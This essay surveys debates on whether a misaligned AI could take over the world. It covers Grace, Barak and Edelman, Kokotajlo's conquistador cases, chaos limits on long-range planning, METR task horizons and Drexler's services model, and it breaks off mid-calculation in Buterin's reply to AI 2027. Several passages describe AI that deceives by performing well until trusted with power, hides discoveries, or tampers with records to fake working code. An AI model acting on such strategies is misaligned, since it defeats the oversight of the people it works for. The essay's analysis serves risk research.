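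Powerful people can also hire intelligence, which the data don't measure. The head of a large Swedish company can employ economists and lawyers who, on average, score higher than he does. The company's success depends partly on their thinking, so his own score understates how much intelligence his power depends on. But clever employees often work their whole careers for less clever bosses without taking over. The boss can get a second opinion from someone else, and an employee who wanted to seize the company would have to persuade colleagues to help. Neither protection would help much if the employees were all AIs that wanted the same thing.

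### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) turn a similar idea into a general account of how to keep AI under control. They think the word "intelligence" conflates capability, which is what a system can do, with power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". Modern humans are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors, but they can change the planet's climate, so judged by power they are already superintelligent in comparison.

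The fear of AI takeover is that more capability might give AI systems more power, and that more power might then lead to people losing control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably increase indefinitely. People who fear superintelligence tend to think that a capable enough AI will get power whatever anyone does, so they hope to make sure it has good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from getting power. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor likewise argued that even capable systems gain power in the real world only through human and institutional choices.

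They think organisations already make such choices sensibly. A company tries a system on small jobs before giving it large ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it anything important to run.

A policy of rewarding good behaviour with more responsibility would catch a clumsy system, but an AI that was waiting for an opportunity, like the patient one Karnofsky describes, would do small jobs well and be given larger ones. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and they expect developers to get better at detecting it, partly by examining the inside of the model. If they are right, the policy might work, but it would depend on knowing what an AI wants, which is much of what alignment researchers are trying to find out.

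In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a long reply written for the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, Scott Alexander compares the complaint that intelligence is poorly defined to a spoof paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. There may be no good answer to whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. Similarly, nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but he was definitely smarter than a tree shrew.

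Alexander is right that "superintelligence" can be a meaningful term even if its boundaries are vague, but capability is still different from power. Someone can agree that Mozart was far smarter than a tree shrew and still wonder how much he would have achieved if he had been born among tree shrews.

Alexander's stronger point is that people readily give AI access to things. Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution, noting that hospitals and courts have mostly stuck to simple statistical tools for important decisions. Alexander thinks the boldest users will determine how quickly AI is adopted. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says they mostly did so without their institutions' involvement. In a survey of government employees, 51% used AI daily or several times a week. After the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025, its owners took it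 down briefly, and then millions of people went back to asking it factual questions. A later essay, *AI is not normal technology* (2026), makes some of the same points with newer evidence.

A doctor who asks ChatGPT for a second opinion still writes the prescription, so these figures are better evidence of careless access than of lost control. Military use is different because an AI that commands weapons has direct power. Alexander lists the military, governments and AI companies as the three adopters that matter most, and mentions $800 million in contracts between the US Defense Department and four AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so their case for expecting caution doesn't cover the area where a lack of it would be most dangerous.

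### A society of AIs

Grace partly concedes the main reply to her argument, which is that if human power comes from shared knowledge and cooperation, AIs might get both. They can read most of what people have written, and her best guess is that they will be better than people at learning from it and at coordinating. In that case they could be in an even stronger position than their individual intelligence alone would suggest.

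Barak and Edelman compare human society to a grid of very simple computing cells, which can carry out any calculation if there are enough of them. Past a certain point, the grid is limited by its total resources rather than by the cleverness of each cell. They use this to argue against worrying about one brilliant AI, but by the same reasoning a large population of ordinary AIs, such as Karnofsky's copies, could be powerful. Each new copy would start with everything the original model learned, whereas a child needs about twenty years to learn a small part of what humanity knows.

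Reading would not give AIs everything that people get from society. People pick up habits and customs by living among others. A factory owner benefits from the thinking of the engineers who built the factory, even if they never wrote it down. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AIs will have to learn such unwritten knowledge separately in each industry, and sometimes in each organisation. They point out that self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, because mistakes on real roads can do serious harm.

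Alexander replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay comes from how inefficiently present systems learn. An AI that learned as well as a teenager could learn a great deal from ChatGPT's few hundred million conversations a day. If he is right, unwritten knowledge would slow AIs down for a while but not stop them. The need for physical things would hold them back for longer, because an AI cannot copy a power station the way it copies itself. Until AIs had their own power stations, they would depend on the society they were trying to overpower.

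Grace also doubts that moderately superhuman AIs would build up a separate stock of knowledge. Households don't try to invent their own private technology, because it is much easier to sell their work and buy what they need. AIs that sold their work in the same way would make everyone more capable, including the people who might have to fight them. This seems right for AIs that are just doing their jobs. But AIs that planned to take over would have an obvious reason to keep their most useful discoveries secret. If they were doing most of the research, people might not know that anything was missing.

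Grace rewrites the whole argument for AI risk, replacing "AI" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals, can do far more than any individual, seek power, and want somewhat different things from the public. They cause real problems, but people mostly keep them under control. She recognises that this may be because corporations consist of people. A company that decided to overthrow the government would need thousands of employees to go along with it, and some of them would call the police. A society of AIs with a common goal might have no members willing to report such a plan.

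### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Small groups have sometimes taken over large societies with no comparable society of their own nearby. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo uses three cases from the early 1500s to argue that an AI would not need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec Empire, Francisco Pizarro conquered the Inca Empire, and the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean. According to Kokotajlo's earlier post, *Cortes Pizarro and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers and was usually heavily outnumbered.

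The conquistadors had better technology than their opponents, but Kokotajlo doesn't think the advantage was overwhelming. Their guns took two minutes to reload, so they mostly fought with swords. Many of the Spaniards in Mexico swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. They were nearly wiped out several times. Kokotajlo thinks they won because conquest is largely diplomacy. A conqueror wins a battle, gains allies, and uses them to win the next one. Eventually, obeying him looks like the safest choice because everyone expects everyone else to obey.

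Several people objected that disease was the main reason the conquistadors won. Smallpox and other European diseases killed huge numbers of people in the Americas, who had no immunity. Before reading the detailed histories, Kokotajlo himself wrote in *Predictions questions about conquistadors* that he expected to find that disease had helped Pizarro by killing soldiers and starting a civil war among the Incas.

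His first reply is that even if disease destroyed nine-tenths of an empire's strength, an invader who began 10,000 times weaker would still have beaten an opponent 1,000 times stronger. His critics answer that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people loses much more than nine-tenths of its power, because nobody is left to give orders or carry them out. His second reply is that disease did not help Afonso. That is true, but Afonso had more support from home than the others. His is also the weakest example of a takeover, because he wanted ports and trade, which is much less than control of a whole society.

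Local allies explain even more. Kokotajlo says that Cortés's army was 98% native. One commenter on his talk, citing *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, pointed out that the peoples of the region were often enemies and were looking for allies against each other. They may have seen the Spaniards as useful help in a war they already wanted to fight. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, warns that Spanish accounts portray the native population as childlike to justify the conquest, so stories of clever Spaniards outwitting naive locals call for some caution.

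The allies help explain the victory, but they make the aftermath more surprising, because they were armed and vastly outnumbered the Spaniards, yet still ended up under Spanish rule. Spanish control took a long time to establish. The Spaniards at first left most local rulers in place and collected tribute through the existing system, and the last native rebellion in Mexico ended only in 1933. Spain also kept sending people and supplies, which an escaped AI could match only by making more copies of itself or recruiting more humans. Still, Mexico is evidence that a small group can join a coalition as a minor partner and end up in charge.

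Kokotajlo's explanation is that the conquistadors were more cunning because they had more experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Portugal had spent a century seizing ports along the African coast, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if they had been given Cortés's equipment and trained to use it. This fits Grace's view of power rather well, because the Spaniards' society had learned how to conquer other societies, while the Spaniards themselves were not unusually intelligent (Pizarro could not read).

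To apply the cases to AI, Kokotajlo has to assume that greater intelligence could give an AI the advantage that experience gave the Spaniards. It might, since an AI could read every surviving account of conquest. But its human opponents could read them too, whereas the Aztecs and Incas had never heard of Spain.

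## The case that an unpredictable world limits planning

Even a misaligned AI that had read every history of conquest could be unable to tell how its own attempt would turn out. Barak and Edelman argue that extra intelligence helps less and less as the planning horizon grows. The planning horizon is the time that must pass before anyone can judge whether a plan has succeeded.

A task has a short horizon if a plan for it can be tested early, even when the result has to last. A bridge should stand for a century, but engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. A strategy for making a company as valuable as possible over ten years has a long horizon, because nobody can be confident in it until they have tried it. A plan to take over the world would be at least as hard to judge in advance. Barak and Edelman suggest that an AI might have to set up many companies, win political campaigns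 in several countries and build laboratories without anyone noticing.

Barak and Edelman compare planning to weather forecasting. For the next few days, a complex computer model is much more accurate than a simple rule. Its advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer, and eventually nobody can do better than a simple rule, such as predicting the average for the time of year. They expect business and politics to work in a similar way, since the results depend on large numbers of people who are themselves hard to predict. A chess program may sacrifice its queen for reasons that only make sense after working through an enormous number of moves and replies. Barak and Edelman doubt that plans of this kind, which they call "three-dimensional chess", would be much use outside a game.

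### How quickly predictions fail

The mathematics behind this comes from chaos theory. In a chaotic system, small errors in what a forecaster knows grow exponentially:

error after time t = initial error × e^(λt)

The number λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow. A prediction stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate, so

time a prediction lasts = (1/λ) × ln(tolerable error ÷ initial error)

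A forecast's range grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, so huge improvements in precision extend the range only slightly. Suppose errors double every two days and a forecast lasts ten days. If the forecaster measures the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely, the error needs about ten more doublings to reach the same size, because 2^10 is roughly 1,000, so the forecast lasts thirty days. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another twenty days. Forecasting a year ahead would require measurements more than 10^53 times as precise as the original ones.

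Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, applies the same reasoning to a ball bouncing between three round disks, each with a radius of 2 cm and separated by gaps of 5 cm. Two balls that start side by side hit a disk's curved edge at slightly different angles, so they are at least five times as far apart when they reach the next disk. An error the size of an atom therefore grows to 2.4 cm after twelve bounces, which is too large to tell whether the ball will hit the next disk at all. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from doing much better, because fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball's path for more than twelve bounces.

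By the same formula, a player who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict about three bounces. Placing it a million times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, would let the player predict fewer than nine more.

Weather may be even harder to predict than the formula implies. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, say that after about ten days, simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess from historical averages. In the formula, better measurements always add some time to the forecast. But the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that in fluids with movements of many different sizes, the range of a forecast "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error", as Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* recounts. This can happen if smaller errors grow faster. If the first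 improvement in measurement added a week and each later one added half as much as the one before, all the improvements together would never add more than two weeks. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe simulations in which tiny disturbances affect even the largest weather patterns after about two weeks. The extra twenty days in the example above may therefore be more than any real weather forecaster could get.

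A good forecaster can still get much closer to the limit than a bad one. Gilpin (2023) compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 fairly simple chaotic systems. The best were large machine-learning models with no built-in assumptions about such systems, and their predictions stayed accurate for up to two dozen Lyapunov times. An error grows by a factor of about 2.7 in one Lyapunov time (1/λ) and by a factor of about 26 billion in two dozen. Forecasts this long therefore need almost perfect data, which nobody has about a government or an army.

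The evidence that people are chaotic is mixed. According to AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), single neurons can behave chaotically and so can the whole brain during an epileptic seizure, but researchers disagree about normal brain activity. Where a brain is chaotic, errors grow in less than a second. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) concludes that even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would soon stop behaving like the original. If so, an AI could not find the perfect thing to say by testing thousands of sentences on a simulated person. But people can also be predicted in many ways without tracking individual neurons. For example, anyone can predict that most of a bank's staff will turn up on Monday morning.

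Ganguly (2025) treats finite prediction horizons as a strict bound on what intelligent algorithms can do. These horizons limit how far ahead anyone can predict the details of a chaotic system, but they would prevent a takeover only if it required such predictions.

### Headroom

Headroom is how much better than the best humans it is possible to be at a task. Grace thinks this is an open question for the skills that would matter in a takeover, though her guess is that there is a lot. She expects little headroom in three kinds of task:

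- People are already close to perfect. A machine can't beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe, or solve a Rubik's cube much more reliably than the best humans.
- People already get most of the value. If forks are 95% as good as they can be, a machine might improve them faster than human designers do, but it could never make one twice as good.
- Doing better quickly becomes impossible. Long-range weather forecasting is an example, and so are problems that would take any computer too long to solve.

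She expects more headroom in four others:

- In a contest, being slightly better than the opponent can decide everything, so improvement stays valuable for as long as the opponent keeps improving too.
- Some work is twice as valuable if it takes half the time, and thinking is what takes the time.
- For some tasks, there may be theoretical reasons to believe that perfect performance is far above anything yet seen. Grace suggests chess as a possible case.
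- People do some things very inefficiently. They can hold only a few digits in their heads, so it was perhaps predictable that calculators would beat them at arithmetic. Grace says that when she thinks about macroeconomics, she seems to be using her intuitions about water.

A takeover would involve some tasks that leave an AI a lot of room to outperform humans and others that leave little. There might be plenty of room in designing a weapon or finding a flaw in software, but very little in predicting how a dozen governments would react to the weapon.

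A takeover is a contest, and a contest leaves headroom only as long as one side can still play better than the other. Two competent tic-tac-toe players always draw. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who chooses at random will win as often as they lose, even against a superintelligence. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* suggested that defenders could use this by basing some of their decisions on randomness that the AI could not influence. For instance, guards might patrol at random times. Random patrols would help less if the AI had a weapon that worked whenever the guards came.

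Grace also describes what the world might look like if headroom were small. Better advertising would soon meet better resistance, and brilliant AI prosecutors would face equally brilliant AI defence lawyers. Schemes could get only a little more complicated before the world's uncertainty made them unworkable. Science would have a short golden age, but medicine would speed up much less than fields where thinking is the main bottleneck.

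An AI could be far more capable than humans without knowing everything. Another commenter on the same essay imagined an AI that could do the work of ten trillion unusually clever and conscientious people, each thinking a hundred times faster than normal. It would be vastly more capable than humanity, even though it would be no better than anyone else at predicting next month's weather.

### Where extra intelligence helps most

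Barak and Edelman cite Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting. He advises people who want to improve at it to skip questions that a simple rule can answer, and questions so unpredictable that nobody can beat chance, and to work on the ones in between. The weather example shows the same pattern. The original forecaster's predictions last ten days, and the second forecaster's last thirty. Both can forecast five days ahead and neither can usefully forecast day sixty, but only the second has a useful forecast for day twenty.

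So being better at prediction helps most over medium time horizons, and how long those are depends on the system. For weather they are days, but AI Impacts estimates that the slow movement of rock inside the Earth is predictable for at least 100,000 years, if it is chaotic at all. A ten-year plan may still be predictable if it depends on things that change slowly, such as where the power stations are or which countries make computer chips.

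AI Impacts accepts part of Barak and Edelman's argument but thinks it needs correcting. Finding good rules of thumb for an unpredictable world is difficult, so the best performance may take just as much skill at long horizons as at short ones. But each further increase in intelligence brings less benefit at long horizons. The correction also affects how to interpret the Swedish test scores. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, chief executives would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, which they don't. But companies may be choosing people who are slightly less clever and much more charming, which would produce the same scores even if intelligence were useful in the job.

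AI Impacts concludes that the gap between an AI and people with AI tools might be smaller than one would expect, but that nothing in the argument shows it is close to zero. Even a small advantage could matter a great deal if the AI could use it repeatedly. Someone who wins 55% of even bets will be ahead more than 99.9% of the time after a thousand independent bets of equal size. An AI might get rich this way by trading on financial markets, although other traders would copy it or adapt. But it could not make a thousand attempts to seize control of a country, so a small advantage would not accumulate in the same way.

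### Acting without predicting far ahead

People have built cities and fought wars without being able to predict next month's weather. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a reply to arguments like Heninger's, uses this to argue against the simplest version, which would imply that humans can't achieve anything either if planning requires prediction and the world is unpredictable. It argues that sceptics would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularity in the world, leaving an AI with nothing but chaos, and explain why this didn't also rule out further human progress.

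The reply puts a heavy burden on sceptics, which is fair if they claim that an AI could never win. Sceptics who make a weaker claim can argue that the remaining regularities are hard to find and that people will find many of them before an AI does.

Dean Ball, who writes a newsletter on AI policy, makes a broader argument, which *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* quotes in order to reject it. Ball thinks a takeover would have too many steps that need money, dealings with unpredictable systems, secret knowledge or a way past human oversight. His confidence comes from the combination of these obstacles. To use invented numbers, a plan with twenty steps, each with a 90% chance of working, would succeed only 12% of the time. If the AI could retry each failed step once, with the same 90% chance, the plan would succeed 82% of the time. A long plan is therefore much less fragile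 if failures do little damage and go unnoticed, but if the first failure exposes the AI, the chance of success is still only 12%.

The reply to Ball is that an AI would only need to handle complex systems better than people do, not predict them perfectly. The reply uses a thought experiment in which 10,000 copies of an AI each think ten times faster than a person while the rest of the world stands still. In one day they would do about 274 years of thinking. They might find important connections between fields that no single person has studied, as Darwin did when he read Malthus on population. But more thinking would not give them better measurements, so it would not overcome the limits that chaos places on prediction.

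An agent can also handle unpredictability by avoiding chaotic situations or by correcting its course as it goes. A professional pinball player catches the ball on a flipper and aims it up a ramp that reliably returns it. This avoids the chaotic part of the table, so the player can score well without predicting twelve bounces. Someone steering a small boat can correct the course after each wave, so they don't need to know in advance what every wave will do.

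AI Impacts explains that to control a chaotic system, one must be able to push it in the same ways that the errors do, and must correct each error before it grows too large. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay added that other people may be steering too, and that if they can react faster than the AI, they may cancel out its influence even if they are much less intelligent. Another noted that a controller who loses contact with a chaotic system also loses control of it. An AI that had to keep correcting its plan would therefore need constant access to the people and machines involved, and each correction would give someone a chance to notice. This would be a serious problem for an escaped AI hiding on a few servers, but a much smaller one for an AI that already ran the company's email, accounts and security.

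Some routes to takeover need very little prediction. Chaos rules out the stories AI Impacts makes fun of, in which an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice and so starts a chain of events that ends with nanofactories killing everyone. It is much less of an obstacle to Karnofsky's patient AI, which for most of its long wait only has to do its job and watch for an opportunity.

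### Learning from distant rewards

Barak and Edelman also doubt that developers could easily train an AI to make long plans. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, and training strengthens the ones that lead to a reward. Suppose the reward comes only after H steps, and each step has a probability p of leading to a dead end. The chance of getting a reward at all is then

(1 − p)^H

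If a system has a 1% chance of failing at each step, it completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. It completes a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts, and learns very little from the failed attempts. Barak and Edelman say programs could learn chess because the rules allow few moves and because a program can return to an earlier position and try something else. Nobody can rerun an election to see what would have happened with a different speech.

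The formula gives better odds if the system also makes fewer mistakes. If p falls to 0.1%, the chance of finishing 1,000 steps goes back up to 37%. To keep the same chance of success on a task ten times as long, the system has to make mistakes about a tenth as often at each step, which is hard but not exponentially hard. The formula also assumes that mistakes can't be undone, but a programmer who goes down a dead end can usually delete the code and start again. Trainers can also reward progress along the way instead of waiting for the final result.

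Barak and Edelman expect developers to do much of their training on short tasks for this reason. They doubt that an AI would make up for this by learning on the job, because it sees far more during training than any worker sees in a lifetime. It is uncertain whether the skills an AI learns from short tasks would make it good at long ones. A person can learn a lot about running a company from years of smaller jobs, and an AI might do the same.

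### What measured task lengths show

AI systems have become able to do much longer tasks since Barak and Edelman wrote in 2022. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the same tasks take skilled people. It then estimates each model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave a figure of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

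METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. It also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. METR said its June figures for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, were not robust either. These problems do not cast doubt on the overall direction, since the increase from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview is more than 250-fold.

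This is good evidence against a pessimistic reading of the training argument, because AI has moved beyond tasks that take a few minutes despite any difficulty that distant rewards cause. But a 50% success rate is low for a plan with many parts. A model that had to complete ten such tasks in a row, with no second attempts, would succeed about once in a thousand tries.

The figures are much weaker evidence about plans that last for years, because METR's time horizon and Barak and Edelman's planning horizon measure different things. METR measures how much work a task would take a person. Writing a large program might take a year, but the programmer can run it every few minutes to see whether it works, and the computer doesn't change its behavior to stop them. Deciding which of two generals to support in a coup might take an afternoon, but the result might not be clear for a decade. If the 16-hour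 figure doubled every four months, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in a little over two years. That would show that AI could do a year's worth of checkable work, but it would be little evidence of whether AI could choose the right general.

Better evidence would come from AIs that ran real organisations for years against capable rivals, but it would be slow to collect. A laboratory can run thousands of software tasks in a day, but a single test of a five-year strategy takes five years. The same delay would limit how much practice an AI could get at long-term planning.

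## The case that people with AI tools would keep pace

An AI that couldn't plan further ahead than people might still be far better than them at work that someone can check early, such as writing software or designing a molecule. But people could use AI for that work too. An autonomous AI would then face opponents with the best available tools, and some writers think those people would keep up with it.

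### A moving target

Grace points out that what counts as "human-level" changes with the tools people have. In her example, an autonomous AI artist would have been much faster than a person in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a person using an image generator in late 2022. If people keep getting tools with the same abilities as AI agents, the agents may never have an overwhelming advantage at the tasks that matter, though Grace allows that they might.

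She argues that a smaller gap between people and AI would put less pressure on everyone to hand power over, even if AI stayed ahead. A company that could double its output by replacing its managers with AI agents would find that hard to resist, while one that could gain 2% might not bother. Control would pass to AI more slowly, and governments could offset the pressure by subsidising human involvement or putting AI systems at an economic disadvantage. This is a good answer to the argument that AI would take over gradually, but it is less reassuring about an open fight, where a slight advantage may be enough to win.

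Grace lists three advantages that an agent might keep over a person with a tool:

1. There may be no equivalent tool, for instance if developers can't train a system to do the task without producing an agent.
2. An agent knows the final goal and can take it into account at every step. A tool that does one part of a job doesn't know what the whole job is for, so its choices may suit the purpose less well.
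3. People use their own minds more smoothly than they use tools. Someone who can multiply quickly in their head will do it more often than someone who has to get out a calculator.

Grace thinks the smoother interface matters mainly for quick, unimportant tasks. People who are good at mental arithmetic probably buy cheaper groceries, but they don't make much better decisions about large sums, because anyone deciding about a large sum will use a calculator. She is unsure how much the other two advantages matter. If she is right, agents would be clearly better at quick dealings with people and at responding to fast-changing strategic situations, while tools would do most of the large one-off jobs, such as advanced science.

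A takeover might include both kinds of work. Building up money and hardware could take years, which would give people time to consult their tools. The last few hours might be the sort of fast-changing situation where Grace expects agents to do better.

### Hypothesis 2 and the two firms

Barak and Edelman make a similar argument more exact by separating AIs with short-term goals from AIs with long-term goals. They say a system has a goal if the simplest explanation of its past actions is that it was trying to achieve that goal. A goal is long-term if its planning horizon is about as long as that of taking over the world, so winning a chess game counts as short-term. They think a takeover would require two hypotheses to be true:

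- Hypothesis 1: there will be a powerful AI that has long-term goals.
- Hypothesis 2: in several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful.

They are willing to assume the first but doubt the second. A misaligned AI would have to be more powerful than the people of its own time, who would have short-term AIs to help them. If short-term AIs could find security holes and design weapons as well as any other system, a country that used only them would not be at a serious disadvantage.

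Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AIs. Both have excellent engineers, so the main difference is the chief executive. An AI engineer might be much better than an unaided human engineer, but they expect an AI chief executive to have little advantage over a human one, because strategy has a long planning horizon.

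Barak and Edelman also explain how a human chief executive could use AI without giving up control. If an AI adviser suggested selling a product at a loss to gain market share, the chief executive could check whether market share went up. They argue that an AI chief executive would be worth having only if it could succeed with a strategy that showed no measurable progress along the way, which everyone would have to follow blindly until it worked. They think such "three-dimensional chess" has little use outside games, and they doubt that a sensible board would trust it, since people already disagree about how good human chief executives are.

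They apply the same reasoning to Bostrom's list of cognitive superpowers. Hacking, technology research and economic productivity are skills needed by engineers, scientists and middle managers, who mostly work for someone else. They expect extra intelligence to help least with strategy, the skill that would put an AI in charge.

One problem with the comparison is that the all-AI firm can use the same tools. The tools then roughly cancel out, and the result depends on whether the AI at the top is better than the person at the top. Barak and Edelman note in a footnote that teams of people and chess programs used to beat programs playing alone, but nobody seems to have held a major tournament for such teams since the program AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the person would no longer add anything. They would answer that business is much less predictable than chess. Their case therefore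 depends much more on the limits of long-term planning than on how good people's tools are.

The firms also compete by selling things, whereas an AI trying to take over could cheat. A company with a better strategy can still lose everything if its rival breaks into its computers. Human-AI teams would therefore need to be good at defence as well as strategy, and matching the AI's ability would protect them only if attacking were not much easier than defending.

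One commenter on the essay said that an AI needs only one brilliant plan that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that every such plan fails. They don't need to show that much, because the AI would also have to know which plan would work before trying one. Another commenter objected that scientists need long-term aims too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, but his approach wasn't obviously useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. If good science often needs such long-term aims, AIs with short-term goals may be worse at science than Barak and Edelman expect. But a human mathematician could still choose the long-term approach and give the AI one step of the proof at a time.

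### Short-term training and long-term goals

Barak and Edelman don't think that training on short tasks would reliably produce long-term goals unless those goals helped the AI do well in training. For example, suppose developers train an AI to write software by rewarding it whenever its code passes a set of tests, and later have it write the tests too. It could write a faulty test that lowers its score on one task but gives it high scores on all the tasks that follow. Barak and Edelman think it wouldn't, because training rewarded it for each task separately and never for its total score.

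They say this is already visible in GPT-3, an early language model that learned to predict the next piece of human-written text. If it were trying to make its own output as predictable as possible over a long passage, it could keep writing "blah", because after about ten repetitions the next "blah" is nearly certain. It doesn't do this, even though only the first few words would be hard to predict.

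Critics of the essay describe two ways short-term training could still go wrong. In one, an AI happens to pick up a long-term goal during training. It would then have a reason to do well at every short task, because doing badly might cause the training to change its goal. Developers could not tell it apart from an AI that cared only about the tasks by looking at their results.

The other way begins with a company trying to fix an ordinary fault. Suppose it rewards an AI for software that seems to work, and the AI learns to hide errors by tampering with the records. The company discovers this months later and trains the AI not to do it. The AI might stop tampering, or it might learn to tamper only in ways that nobody will discover for years. In the second case, the company would have unintentionally taught it to plan further ahead.

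Barak and Edelman accept that short-term training might accidentally produce long-term goals, but they think preventing this would be easier than giving good goals to an AI that was meant to have long-term ones. They also point out that Hypothesis 2 requires the accident to happen to every powerful system in several key domains. They are right that occasional accidents would not establish Hypothesis 2, but these could still cause serious trouble if people didn't know which systems were affected, and therefore which of their tools they could rely on in a fight.

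Barak and Edelman suggest that developers could extract useful short-term components from a system with long-term goals. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and some of its components inspired improvements to Stockfish, a partly hand-designed program that later beat programs trained the way AlphaZero was. People may also be able to check reasoning they could never have produced. It took thousands of years to discover quantum mechanics, but undergraduates can now learn it. These examples involve a game and a theory that anyone can test by experiment, so they are only weak evidence that people could do the same with an AI that was trying to mislead them.

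### Services instead of agents

Drexler (2019) questions whether anyone would need a general-purpose agent. His report for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services that each do a bounded kind of task. A translation system, for example, could be far better than any human translator and contain a great deal of knowledge about the world, while aiming only to produce a good translation.

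In Drexler's model, one of the services would be developing new services. The collection could therefore grow to cover almost any intellectual task without any single system pursuing goals in the world. AI would still speed up AI research, but through ordinary research and development rather than through an agent rewriting itself. Agents that could rewrite themselves would become easier to build but less useful. This extends Grace's point about a moving target much further, since people would probably have superintelligent services before they had to face a superintelligent agent.

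Drexler warns that the services could help people build dangerous agents and could make people with bad intentions more powerful. He also says the safeguards in his model would reduce the problem of controlling agents without solving it.

Drexler argued that general agents offered "no compelling value", but developers have built them. A single model can now translate, write programs and operate a computer. It still mostly does bounded jobs for customers, so in practice it often resembles one of Drexler's services. But a general model that only translates all day still has its other skills, which matters for a takeover because a program that could only translate would be little use for planning a coup.

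### Trust, speed and competition

Grace thinks AI systems have a serious disadvantage as employees because people don't understand them well enough to know what they value or how they will behave. A slightly misaligned system does its job less well, and even a perfectly aligned one is worth less to an employer who can't verify its alignment. She notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. If people with AI tools can do a job almost as well as an AI agent, she expects employers to choose the people whenever trust matters.

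How far this protects other people depends on who would be harmed if an agent went wrong. Suppose an agent would earn a company 10% more than a human-AI team, but with a 1% chance of causing a loss twenty times as large as the team's earnings. The expected loss is 20% of those earnings, so the company should keep the team. But if nine-tenths of the loss would fall on other people, the company's own expected loss is only 2%, and it makes more money by using the agent. Grace agrees that companies will probably use systems that act more independently than is good for society. A takeover is an extreme case, because almost all the harm would fall on people outside the company. Employers might also misjudge the risk, since a patient AI like the one Karnofsky describes would have an excellent record.

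Companies may also want to remove people because people are slow. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, including five hours of human decisions. If AI does the other 95 hours of work a hundred times faster, the team finishes in about six hours. A fully automated company that did everything a hundred times faster would finish in one. Better tools could not get the team below five hours unless people made decisions faster or made fewer of them.

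Drexler replies that people can guide and monitor fast AI research from outside without having to approve each step. He distinguishes basic research from uses of AI that affect the world directly, which raise different concerns. He also argues that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. This is plausible for decisions that come up once a year, where a week's delay does little harm, but much less so in a battle or cyberattack, where a commander who stopped to think for an hour might lose.

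People could also keep the right to decide but stop using it, like the managers in Sotala's imaginary company. Drexler thinks AI advisers could offer people several plans, with the expected costs, benefits and risks of each, without trying to influence their choice. But he admits that competition may favour systems whose messages are appealing in harmful ways.

### Buterin's answer to AI 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. In one of its endings, an American company called OpenBrain wrongly believes that its AIs are aligned. An AI called Consensus-1 ends up in control of the world and kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote a response, which Kokotajlo (2025) reposted with his own comments in *Vitalik's Response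 to AI 2027*.

Buterin's main objection is that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet the scenario also expects cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. People who could do that, he argues, could also clean the air in buildings, detect infections within hours and strengthen their immune systems. He guesses that cleaner air would cut the spread of an airborne disease to a quarter, that immediate warnings to infected people would cut it to a third of what was left, and that even a crude boost to immunity would divide it by another 1.5:

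total reduction = 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18 times

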